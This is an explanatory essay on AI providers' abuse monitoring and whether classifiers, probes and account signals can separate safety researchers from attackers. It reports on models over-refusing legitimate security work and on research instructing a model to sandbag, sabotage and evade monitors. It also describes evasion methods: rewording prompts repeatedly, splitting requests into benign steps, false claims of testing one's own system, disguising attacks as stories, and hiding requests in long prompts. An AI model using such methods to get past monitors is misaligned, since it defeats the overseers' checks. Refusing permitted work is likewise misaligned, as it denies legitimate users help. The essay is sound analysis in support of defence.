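# Can abuse monitoring tell safety researchers apart from malicious users of AI models?

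## Abuse monitoring and the people it has to tell apart

Abuse monitoring is the set of automated and human checks that an AI company runs on the use of its models to find and stop misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all run such checks, and the consequences for a user range from one refused answer to a permanent ban. Many of the requests they check are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could come from a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, or from a criminal who has obtained someone else's code and wants a way in. A good answer would help both of them. Can the AI company tell which of the two it is dealing with, and how often does it get this wrong?

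An attacker here is someone who uses a model to harm others. A researcher is someone who sends risky-looking requests in good faith, including many people outside universities, such as penetration testers. A request is dual-use if the answer can serve both protective and harmful purposes.

### From a request to a ban

The large providers' systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same order. Checking starts while the model is still answering, with classifiers, which are programs that score text or activity for likely misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of checks for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. A fast classifier determines whether a message touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, the message goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained to place the response in a taxonomy of threats and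 to block it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. When the probe fires, the system pauses the answer, runs a separate check, and either resumes the answer or blocks it. All of these checks use the conversation, plus the activations where there is a probe.

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the response away from harm, instead of refusing (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also set Fable 5's classifiers to flag requests that the company knew were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Some of the mistaken blocks that researchers encounter are therefore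 deliberate.

The next stage is to review the account as a whole, because some misuse is invisible in any one message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the model's safeguards. To catch such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. It also compares spikes in an account's activity with typical use. OpenAI sets risk thresholds, and an account that reaches one may receive deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review.

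Account-level scoring needs stored data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, the interface developers use to build on its models, for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs, which has made it hard to monitor behaviour across an account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reports that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, and previews a system for finding patterns across interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. In June 2026, Anthropic instead required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. After regulated industries objected, it announced a scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*,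 in which the customer stores the data and Anthropic's software analyses it.

Human reviewers come third, and they get more context. At OpenAI they consider the flagged content, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". At Microsoft, authorised employees confirm or correct the classifier's label. At Anthropic, nobody can read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can get access after a flag (a monitor's decision that a request, session or account needs action or review), and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic also has investigators who study the worst cases and, according to its *Threat Intelligence*, work out who is behind the activity where the evidence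 allows. They use industry reports and hacker forums as well as the company's own logs.

Under Anthropic's newer scheme for businesses, flags go to the customer's own staff. Customers asked for this mainly because rules restrict who may see their data. It may also improve decisions about flagged activity, since a bank's security team should know whether the bank ordered a penetration test that week, while Anthropic would have to ask.

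For Astra, OpenAI's options then include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for a trusted access programme, loss of the most advanced cyber or biology capabilities, and suspension or a ban. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may catch some valuable defensive work. It can also affect people who did nothing. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire organisation can temporarily lose API access because of suspicious traffic, unless it labels each end user with a separate identifier. Users who think the restriction is a mistake can contact support before the seven-day period ends. When OpenAI bans someone, it also aims to close their other accounts and stop them opening new ones.

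### Researchers whose work resembles misuse

Model testers are perhaps in the most awkward position. Their job is to find jailbreaks before attackers do, which requires repeatedly trying to defeat the safeguards, and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit such attempts. To measure how often a technique works, a tester will also send many variations of one prompt, the pattern that Anthropic cites as a reason for keeping data. Yet the companies want this work. OpenAI had four private firms attack Astra's safeguards through a special testing interface, and Anthropic invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A contracted tester differs from an intruder in having an agreement with the company, but that agreement does not appear in the prompts.

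In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also mistakenly flags more routine coding and debugging.

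Security professionals do some of the same tasks as attackers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws), exploit development, and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Anthropic notes that professionals do these things daily and that the work is risky because it is designed to imitate an attack. In its account, legitimate work is distinguished by who does it and under what authorisation. The prohibited class includes evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of this too, but prohibits it because these activities are frequent in real attacks and the possible harm is large.

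Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and they often have to provoke bad behaviour to examine it. OpenAI staff instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, carry out sabotage tasks and evade the company's monitors, and published what they found. An outside researcher who repeats the experiment sends similar instructions through an ordinary account. Safety research can also overlap with commercial work. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about building cutting-edge AI and about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Safety research on how training shapes behaviour can involve both.

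Scientists in dual-use fields, especially biology, face the broadest restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives among legitimate users. OpenAI's restrictions are narrower, but they still cover work that a vaccine laboratory might need help with. For people outside its access programme, OpenAI restricts help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin.

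### The attackers

The best public count of attackers in cybersecurity comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts took 13,873 actions, used 482 different techniques and covered all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders operate. Penetration testers plan their exercises from the same catalogue, so the range of techniques does little to distinguish them from attackers. The sample also leaves out the attackers Anthropic missed, and the total does not show whether any of the 832 accounts belonged to researchers.

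Other attackers look nothing like security professionals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes cases that include romance scams and covert influence operations. A scammer's messages are likely to resemble ordinary correspondence, so the people at risk of being flagged by mistake are mostly ordinary users. In biology, OpenAI plans for threats from lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. It expects a novice to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps, which gives a monitor several chances to detect the misuse. An expert working on a new pathogen is harder to detect, because their questions would presumably read much like those of any other virologist.

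Attackers also imitate researchers. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, points out that a user can put a sentence about testing "my own system" in front of a harmful request, or split the request into steps that each seem benign. For example, a user who wants a port scanner, which looks for possible ways into a network, can ask separately for a script that counts through numbers and a few lines of code that connect to one port. Some attackers also take over a real customer's account. Anthropic has seen misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, where the name on the account belongs to an innocent organisation.

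### Content, intent and identity

Detecting bad actors involves at least three tasks, though people often speak of it as one. A monitoring system can do well at one of them and fail at the others.

A classifier can try to recognise risky content from the text alone, by judging what a request is about and what the answer would enable. Irregular suggests weighing how likely a technique is to serve harm and how much expertise it reflects. For instance, non-standard encryption of a large part of a file system usually points to ransomware, whereas material from an undergraduate course adds little to what an attacker could look up. But even a classifier that recognised risky content perfectly would flag both the penetration tester and the criminal, because the content of their requests is the same.

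It is seldom clear from the text of a request whether the person wants to use the answer for harm, since anyone can state a good purpose. Providers therefore infer intent from behaviour over time. OpenAI, for example, may act against dual-use activity when it sees a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. Escalation is reasonable evidence of harmful intent, but a security researcher making progress on a hard target escalates too.

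Verifying a user's identity requires evidence from outside the conversation. For example, applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes some blocks for approved professionals, are asked for details about themselves, their organisation and their security work. But identity is only indirect evidence of intent. A verified employee can go beyond the agreed scope, and OpenAI lists both out-of-scope use and compromised accounts among the risks within trusted groups. An unverified user may be a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

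In 2026, Anthropic cut off several life scientists because their requests were sensitive and they had concealed their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The requests could have been legitimate science (one concerned a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus), and Anthropic acted without knowing what the users intended.

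### Counting the mistakes

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs. The counts in this table are invented, and each account in it belongs to either an attacker or a legitimate user.

| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Researchers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Other legitimate users | 80 | 9,720 | 9,800 |
| All | 280 | 9,820 | 10,100 |

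The detection rate is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags, which in the table is 80 of 100 attackers, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it flags, here 200 of 10,000 accounts, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real misuse, here 80 of 280, or about 29%. The base rate is the share of everything the monitor examines that is misuse, here about 1%.

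A company could truthfully report a 2% false positive rate for this monitor while it flagged 60% of the researchers on the platform, because most legitimate users never ask about exploits or viruses and are rarely flagged. The monitor flags 80% of attackers, 60% of researchers and less than 1% of the general public, so it separates attackers from the public very well but from researchers badly. Only the comparison between attackers and researchers is much use for judging whether monitoring can tell the two groups apart.

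A monitor's error rates also depend on whether they are counted per request or per person. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that this version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, which gives a detection rate of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. But each request was labeled harmful or benign regardless of who might send it, so these rates measure how well the safeguards recognize risky content. They don't show what share of biologists would be blocked or what share of attackers would get through.

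Filling in the table for a real system is even harder. A provider knows the bottom row because it can count its own flags, but it has to investigate the 280 flagged accounts to divide them among the rows above. Even an investigation may not show where an account belongs. Anthropic closed the life scientists' accounts without knowing which row they belonged in. The provider also won't find the 20 attackers the monitor missed, who are among thousands of unflagged accounts, unless something else reveals them.

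## What can be read from the request itself

A monitor that judges a conversation in isolation has only the text and the numbers the model computes while processing it, with no information about who the user is. Most published measurements of AI monitors were made under these conditions, and the most detailed ones deal with cybersecurity.

### How classifiers and probes work

A text classifier is often a language model that takes a conversation and a written policy as input and returns a verdict or a score. The provider can change the policy by editing the instructions, but must run a second model over all of the first model's input and output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier text classifier added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use.

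Probes are much cheaper because they reuse work that the model has already done. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the text. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score is

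s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then turns s into a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, developers give it examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The probe therefore learns whatever distinction the labels draw. If the labels mark dangerous content, it will detect dangerous content, whoever wrote it.

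The monitor flags a request when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate work, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Averaging over the whole text can miss a harmful request inside a very long prompt, such as one padded with whole code repositories, because the request barely moves the average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their averaging probe for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 99% of these attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixes this but produces false alarms, since a long innocent text has many chances to contain a suspicious token. One such probe flagged 82% of long benign prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages.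 It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts.

### The Iris probe

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of a probe's training data in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They work at Reflection AI, where they built Iris Cyber Probe to monitor the company's model, Beam. Iris has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than Beam has, and it keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages.

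The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations. Just over half came from deployment, about a third from automated red teaming, and the rest from two outside vendors. In the red teaming, one AI model played the attacker against another. The attacker could rewind the conversation and try again, or alter the results returned by the target's tools. The starting goals drew on MITRE ATT&CK. Defensive techniques such as writing patches always counted as harmless, offensive ones such as stealing credentials always counted as harmful, and dual-use ones such as network scanning counted as harmful only when the purpose was malicious.

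A language model also did the labelling. It split each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and applied a fixed series of policy questions to each chunk. If the answers were inconclusive, it left the chunk unlabelled. The training set had just over a million labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful.

For the main test, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set, then ran it on 6,282 new conversations. Iris detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%.

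That gap shrinks a lot when the monitors only have to detect whether a conversation contains any harm. Iris detected 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. Iris is better at finding the harmful step, which matters for a provider that wants to interrupt the model at the right moment, but at this threshold it was only slightly better at picking out conversations for human review. Its lead was larger at a stricter threshold meant to flag 1% of benign conversations, where it detected 80.2% against Kimi K3's 64.9%. On single requests outside a longer conversation, the text monitors did better at low false positive rates. At the main setting, Kimi K3 caught 75.5% of harmful requests and flagged 2.9% of benign ones, while Iris caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

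How often Iris flagged legitimate conversations depended heavily on where they came from. All the rates below use the same threshold.

| Source of the benign conversations | Share that Iris flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Reflection's automated red teaming | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake (a vendor; single-turn security conversations) | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (a company that attacks AI systems to test them; agent sessions) | 19.3% |

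The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but the pattern is what we would expect if false positives were concentrated among people whose work is close to hacking. The first row describes programmers, so a provider that quoted only that row would leave these people out.

### Error rates on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' results are unusually useful here because their test data separates ordinary users from security users. Their "hard negatives" are benign security requests that look like attacks at first glance, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a request to check code for vulnerabilities. The next table compares the probe they selected with two Gemini models used as text classifiers.

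| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short security requests | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Longer security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Conversations that escalate | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
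| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

All three monitors flagged benign security requests at least nine times as often as ordinary coding requests, partly by design. The researchers considered it acceptable to flag a security request by mistake now and then, so their formula for overall error gave a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a benign security request (a "hard negative"). The validation data used to set the flagging threshold contained no hard negatives, so false positives on security requests did not affect the threshold.

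The last row is the most worrying for anyone hoping to stop attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those prompts by working each attack into a narrative, and a single attempt per attack was about as effective as a more elaborate search. The probe had seen no such prompts in training and missed over 40% of them. People who disguise their requests are therefore the most likely to get through, and a researcher with nothing to hide has little reason to disguise anything.

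The two kinds of monitor can be combined in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes those with middling scores to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Kramár and colleagues still conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

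*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) began with people known to be legitimate, whereas the previous two studies began with texts and asked whether they were harmful. The researchers collected 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They measured the models' own refusals, which come from training rather than from a separate monitor. But the models also had only the text to judge by, and any refusal was a mistake because the students were legitimate.

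The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama 3.3 at 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (making a computer's configuration more secure) at 43.8%, then malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 alarming words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two sets contain different requests, and people probably use these words more when the task itself is riskier, although Campbell and colleagues describe the sets as equivalent in meaning. Their further analysis also suggests that the words only partly explain the refusals. Predictions based on the alarming words and claims of authorisation were little better than chance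 (a score of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to how close a request was in meaning to harmful ones.

Stating authorisation did not help. Students who mentioned that they were on the defending team, or that this was a competition, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. When the request also contained an alarming word, the rate was 50%. After the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because they don't report rerunning the unchanged requests. In the example they print, the rewording also changed more than the claim.

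One explanation they offer is that attackers often pretend to be authorised, so models learn to treat the claim as a trick. That would be reasonable if attackers made the claim more often than researchers do, but the study included no attackers, so it can't test this. Newer models may err in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

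The refusal rates are probably overestimates, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. All three models also date from 2024. I would put more weight on the differences between tasks than on any single percentage.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into the four classes mentioned earlier. Anthropic's published list is more specific than most company policies.

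| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, phishing that delivers malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
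| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, apart from mistakes within the safety margin |

The benign class includes malware analysis and incident response, which the older models often refused at the student competition. The prohibited class covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders. A vulnerability counts as low-risk once other models can find it, so a request that is blocked one year may be allowed the next.

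Anthropic has published little about how often these classifiers are wrong. At launch, it reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) notes, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. The rate among penetration testers, whose daily work is in a blocked class, must be far higher than the average. Exam questions also trigger the safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing.

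Anthropic blocks the high-risk class on Fable 5 because a classifier that reads only the request can't check whether the work is authorised.

### When both groups send the same text

A likelihood ratio quantifies this limit. It is how many times more often a signal appears among attackers than among a comparison group. For a flag, this is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The Gemini probe flagged 91.4% of short attacks and 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, a ratio of about 130. It flagged 6.7% of the benign security requests, so the ratio for that comparison is about 14. Iris detected 89.8% of the harmful Gray Swan conversations and flagged 19.3% of the benign ones, a ratio of about 5.

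The odds that a user is an attacker after seeing a signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio, so the share of flagged users who are attackers also depends on the base rate. If attackers and researchers are equally likely to send a particular text, its ratio is 1 and reading it doesn't change the odds.

A classifier that reads only the text of a request gives identical text the same score, whoever sent it. A probe that reads the model's activations has the same limit, because the model computes those activations from the text. Better training can help a monitor use more of the information in a request, but it can't add information about the sender that the request lacks.

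In practice, the two groups' requests overlap only in part, and the size of the overlap limits how well any monitor can tell the groups apart from the request alone. Suppose that 70% of attackers' requests and 70% of researchers' requests consist of the same texts in the same proportions, and that the remaining 30% of each is distinctive. A perfect classifier could flag the distinctive 30% of attackers' requests without flagging any of the researchers'. To detect 80% of attackers' requests, it would also have to flag shared texts that make up 50% of each group's requests, including the researchers'. At any threshold, the detection rate could exceed the false positive rate among researchers by at most 30 percentage points.

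### How often the texts really are the same

None of these studies measured the overlap directly, but several results suggest that it is far from complete, at least for researchers who defend systems. The refusal rates at the student competition imply that only about one request in twenty contained any of the 11 alarming words. Much of what defenders ask about is routine administration. The Gemini probe flagged more than 90% of short attacks but fewer than 10% of short security requests, which would be impossible if the two kinds of text were the same.

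Experts chose and labelled the requests behind that second result by reading them, though, so the test set consists of cases where a reader could tell. A request that both a penetration tester and a criminal would send still has to be given one label or the other. One of the paper's own examples of an attack is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", which is about a standard way of breaking into databases through web forms. Students on security courses often ask this. Similarly, the labelling model in the Iris study classified all but 0.3% of the requests in the test data, but its policy is mainly about what a text asks for or provides, so a clear classification can still leave complete uncertainty about the person who sent the request.

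Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic reports that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that an update to Fable 5 cut blocks in biology by about 85%. If the safeguards did stay as strong, many of the blocked requests must have differed from real attacks in ways that a better classifier or a narrower policy could use. A good part of the burden on researchers therefore seems to come from crude boundaries and deliberate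 caution, which can be fixed.

The target of an attack is one clue in a request that still helps to tell safety researchers from malicious users. The conversation sometimes shows whether the target is a practice machine in a sealed container or a company's payroll server. This is more likely when the model works as an agent, because its tools return file contents and machine names. The policy behind Iris takes containment into account, but it requires the containment to cover every relevant operation and has no blanket exception for requests framed as exercises.

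The scope of a request is another clue. A professional penetration test usually covers an agreed list of systems, so a request that reflects such limits looks more like authorised work than one aimed at everything in reach. But legitimate users are often careless about scope. One student at the competition asked for a tool to scan "every web app on the network" and try default passwords every five seconds, a request an intruder could also have written.

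Operational detail probably reveals the most. Explaining a famous breach gives an attacker little, whereas step-by-step commands against a live system can do immediate damage. In one test conversation from the Iris study, the user presented the task as routine work to close down a billing system, then asked the model to overwrite the payment ledger with random data so that nobody could recover the original. Iris flagged the request, but Kimi K3 scored it just below its threshold. Irregular adds that a request to exploit a flaw announced this week is more worrying than one about a flaw patched on most systems years ago.

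An attacker can fake the first two clues by describing a victim's network as a laboratory or inventing a scope agreement. Detail is harder to hide, because someone who wants the model to carry out an attack eventually has to give it the real target and steps. But a penetration tester, whom a client pays to break in, also has to name a live system that belongs to someone else and describe the steps an intruder would take. These clues therefore help distinguish attackers from students, system administrators and malware analysts, but are little help in distinguishing them from penetration testers.

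### Whether the benign data included adversarial researchers

Model testers are an even harder case, because their requests are meant to be harmful. None of the three studies clearly counted them among its legitimate users. The competition study used requests from the student defenders but none from the professionals attacking them, who would have been more like model testers. The benign data for Gemini came from ordinary traffic, people learning or practising secure development, and synthetic conversations. The closest match in any of the studies is the set of benign Gray Swan conversations, but by definition these contain no chunk that the labelling model marked as harmful.

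The data include good-faith testers but group them with malicious users. The jailbreaks in the Gemini tests count as attacks, although researchers produced them. In the Iris test set, 1,369 of the 2,828 conversations with harmful content came from Reflection's own red teaming or from the vendors. In a separate test, Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam, and 1,282 succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,195 of them, or 93%, by the end of the model's response. They report this as a detection rate, and it is a good one for a provider worried about criminals. But Gray Swan is a security company doing legitimate testing. If its staff ran the same attacks from ordinary accounts, Iris would flag those too, and the 93% would be a false positive rate.

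## What an account's history and connections add

Gray Swan's testers and a criminal could send Beam the same prompts, so providers need information beyond the prompts to tell them apart. They look at what the account did before and afterwards, how it pays, where it connects from, and which other accounts it is linked to.

An account's history and connections can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing inside an exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. However, Anthropic had to tell this fraud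 apart from ordinary app developers, and safety researchers share far more of an attacker's habits than those developers do.

### Adding up the signals

For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI tracked each account's total risk over time, using strikes and referral to expert reviewers. It reasoned that serious cyberattacks are long campaigns, so single actions are a poor basis for judging them. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI can run extra checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject, if the account has recently sent a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky. According to OpenAI, these checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them, and a notice about them doesn't mean that the user broke the rules.

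A penetration tester can presumably reach such a volume in a normal week's work, and OpenAI is still calibrating its cybersecurity thresholds.

In principle, several weak signals can add up to strong evidence. If the signals are independent of each other within each group, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Two signals with ratios of 4 and 3 together raise the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 12 only if the signals are independent, and often they are not. Suppose that 40% of attackers and 10% of researchers hide their network address, and that exactly the same people also register with a disposable email address. Each signal has a ratio of 4, and the two together still have a ratio of 4, because the second adds no information. Multiplying them would wrongly give 16. This kind of error would mainly affect researchers who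 care about privacy, since one habit produces several signals.

### What the account does

An attacker's requests often follow the stages of an intrusion, from mapping a network to breaking in and taking data. A penetration tester's requests follow the same order because the test imitates an attack. The sequence therefore helps distinguish either of them from a web developer but does little to distinguish attackers from testers.

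Model testers can have the most alarming account histories, with thousands of harmful prompts built from one template. The variety of harms in those prompts might count in the tester's favour, because someone working through a list of harms may ask about malware, fraud and toxins within an hour, while a criminal with one goal has little reason to. A score that only adds up flags would treat that variety as further evidence against the tester.

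Bulk testing also has malicious uses. In one case Anthropic describes, an AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities into its own model. Before that campaign, the lab's record would have looked much like a safety evaluation, and its use of the results revealed its purpose.

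The live systems an account targets are another signal that depends on history. OpenAI's taxonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex classes vulnerability research and large-scale scanning as dual-use, and unauthorised or destructive actions on other people's systems as harmful. Penetration testers also work on other people's systems, but with permission that isn't visible to the model. A list of targets collected over several weeks can help distinguish them from attackers. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's case studies planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and arms companies, and a contract with one client is unlikely to cover all of those. Bug hunters, however, also probe many unrelated companies. A provider could compare their targets with the companies that publish bounty programmes, although one extortionist claimed to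 have collected bounties from two of their own victims.

What users do once the model's help has worked probably separates researchers from malicious users most clearly in cybersecurity. A penetration tester who gets into a mailbox normally records how and reports it. The Russian group exported whole mailboxes in bulk, and the criminals in the same set of cases demanded ransoms. A weapons team in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed, which showed that the project had moved from the computer to physical testing.

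This signal tends to arrive after some of the harm has happened, and it depends on the user returning to the model with the results. It is much less useful in biology, where legitimate scientists carry out the experiments they plan too.

### Where the account comes from

How well network origin identifies attackers depends on the group they are compared with. Tor hides where its users connect from, and many companies block it. Blake Entrekin, the deputy head of information security at HackerOne, said in *Filtering Noise from Malicious Activity by Combining Automation, Human Judgment, and Governance* (Pandagle, 2025) that Tor traffic is a routine part of how researchers work. If 30% of both attackers and bug hunters used Tor, but only 1% of ordinary customers did (the figures are invented), Tor use would have a likelihood ratio of 30 for telling attackers from ordinary customers. The ratio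 for telling attackers from bug hunters would be 1, which means Tor use would not help distinguish them.

HackerOne's users are researchers, so it can use typical researcher behaviour as its baseline. It looks for departures such as unusual timing, odd patterns in submitted reports, and signals from its login systems. An AI company that compares each account with its typical customer will find bug hunters unusual from the start. But attackers can imitate even HackerOne's baseline, and Entrekin says they increasingly copy the rhythm of genuine vulnerability reports, sometimes with AI.

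Payment can give clearer evidence. According to Anthropic, networks that resell access to Claude open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. A good-faith researcher has no reason to use a stolen card, so the likelihood ratio for this signal should be high even when the comparison group is researchers. But it will miss many attackers, because some pay legitimately and others use free accounts. An Iranian group that built surveillance software, for example, used free accounts spread across 16 organisations.

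Theft can also make this evidence misleading. In one set of intrusions, criminals stole a company's API key (the credential that lets software use a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's payment details and customer history would have been genuine, but they belonged to the company it was stolen from.

Links between accounts, such as shared servers or payment details, can lead investigators to activity that a classifier would never flag. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a team in Russia that was building software for a drone swarm, and eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. In its conventional weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved, which makes sense if those people would otherwise switch accounts.

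Researchers' accounts can also be linked, since colleagues at a university or security firm may share a network, a billing account and a set of test prompts. If the provider mistakenly bans one of them, their link to the banned account counts as evidence against the others. How strongly it counts depends on how much weight the provider gives a link on its own, and the companies have said little about this.

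### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest public study of account histories, analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence, and attempts to evade detection |
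| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Classifier scores, and investigators' judgement of actual or possible consequences |

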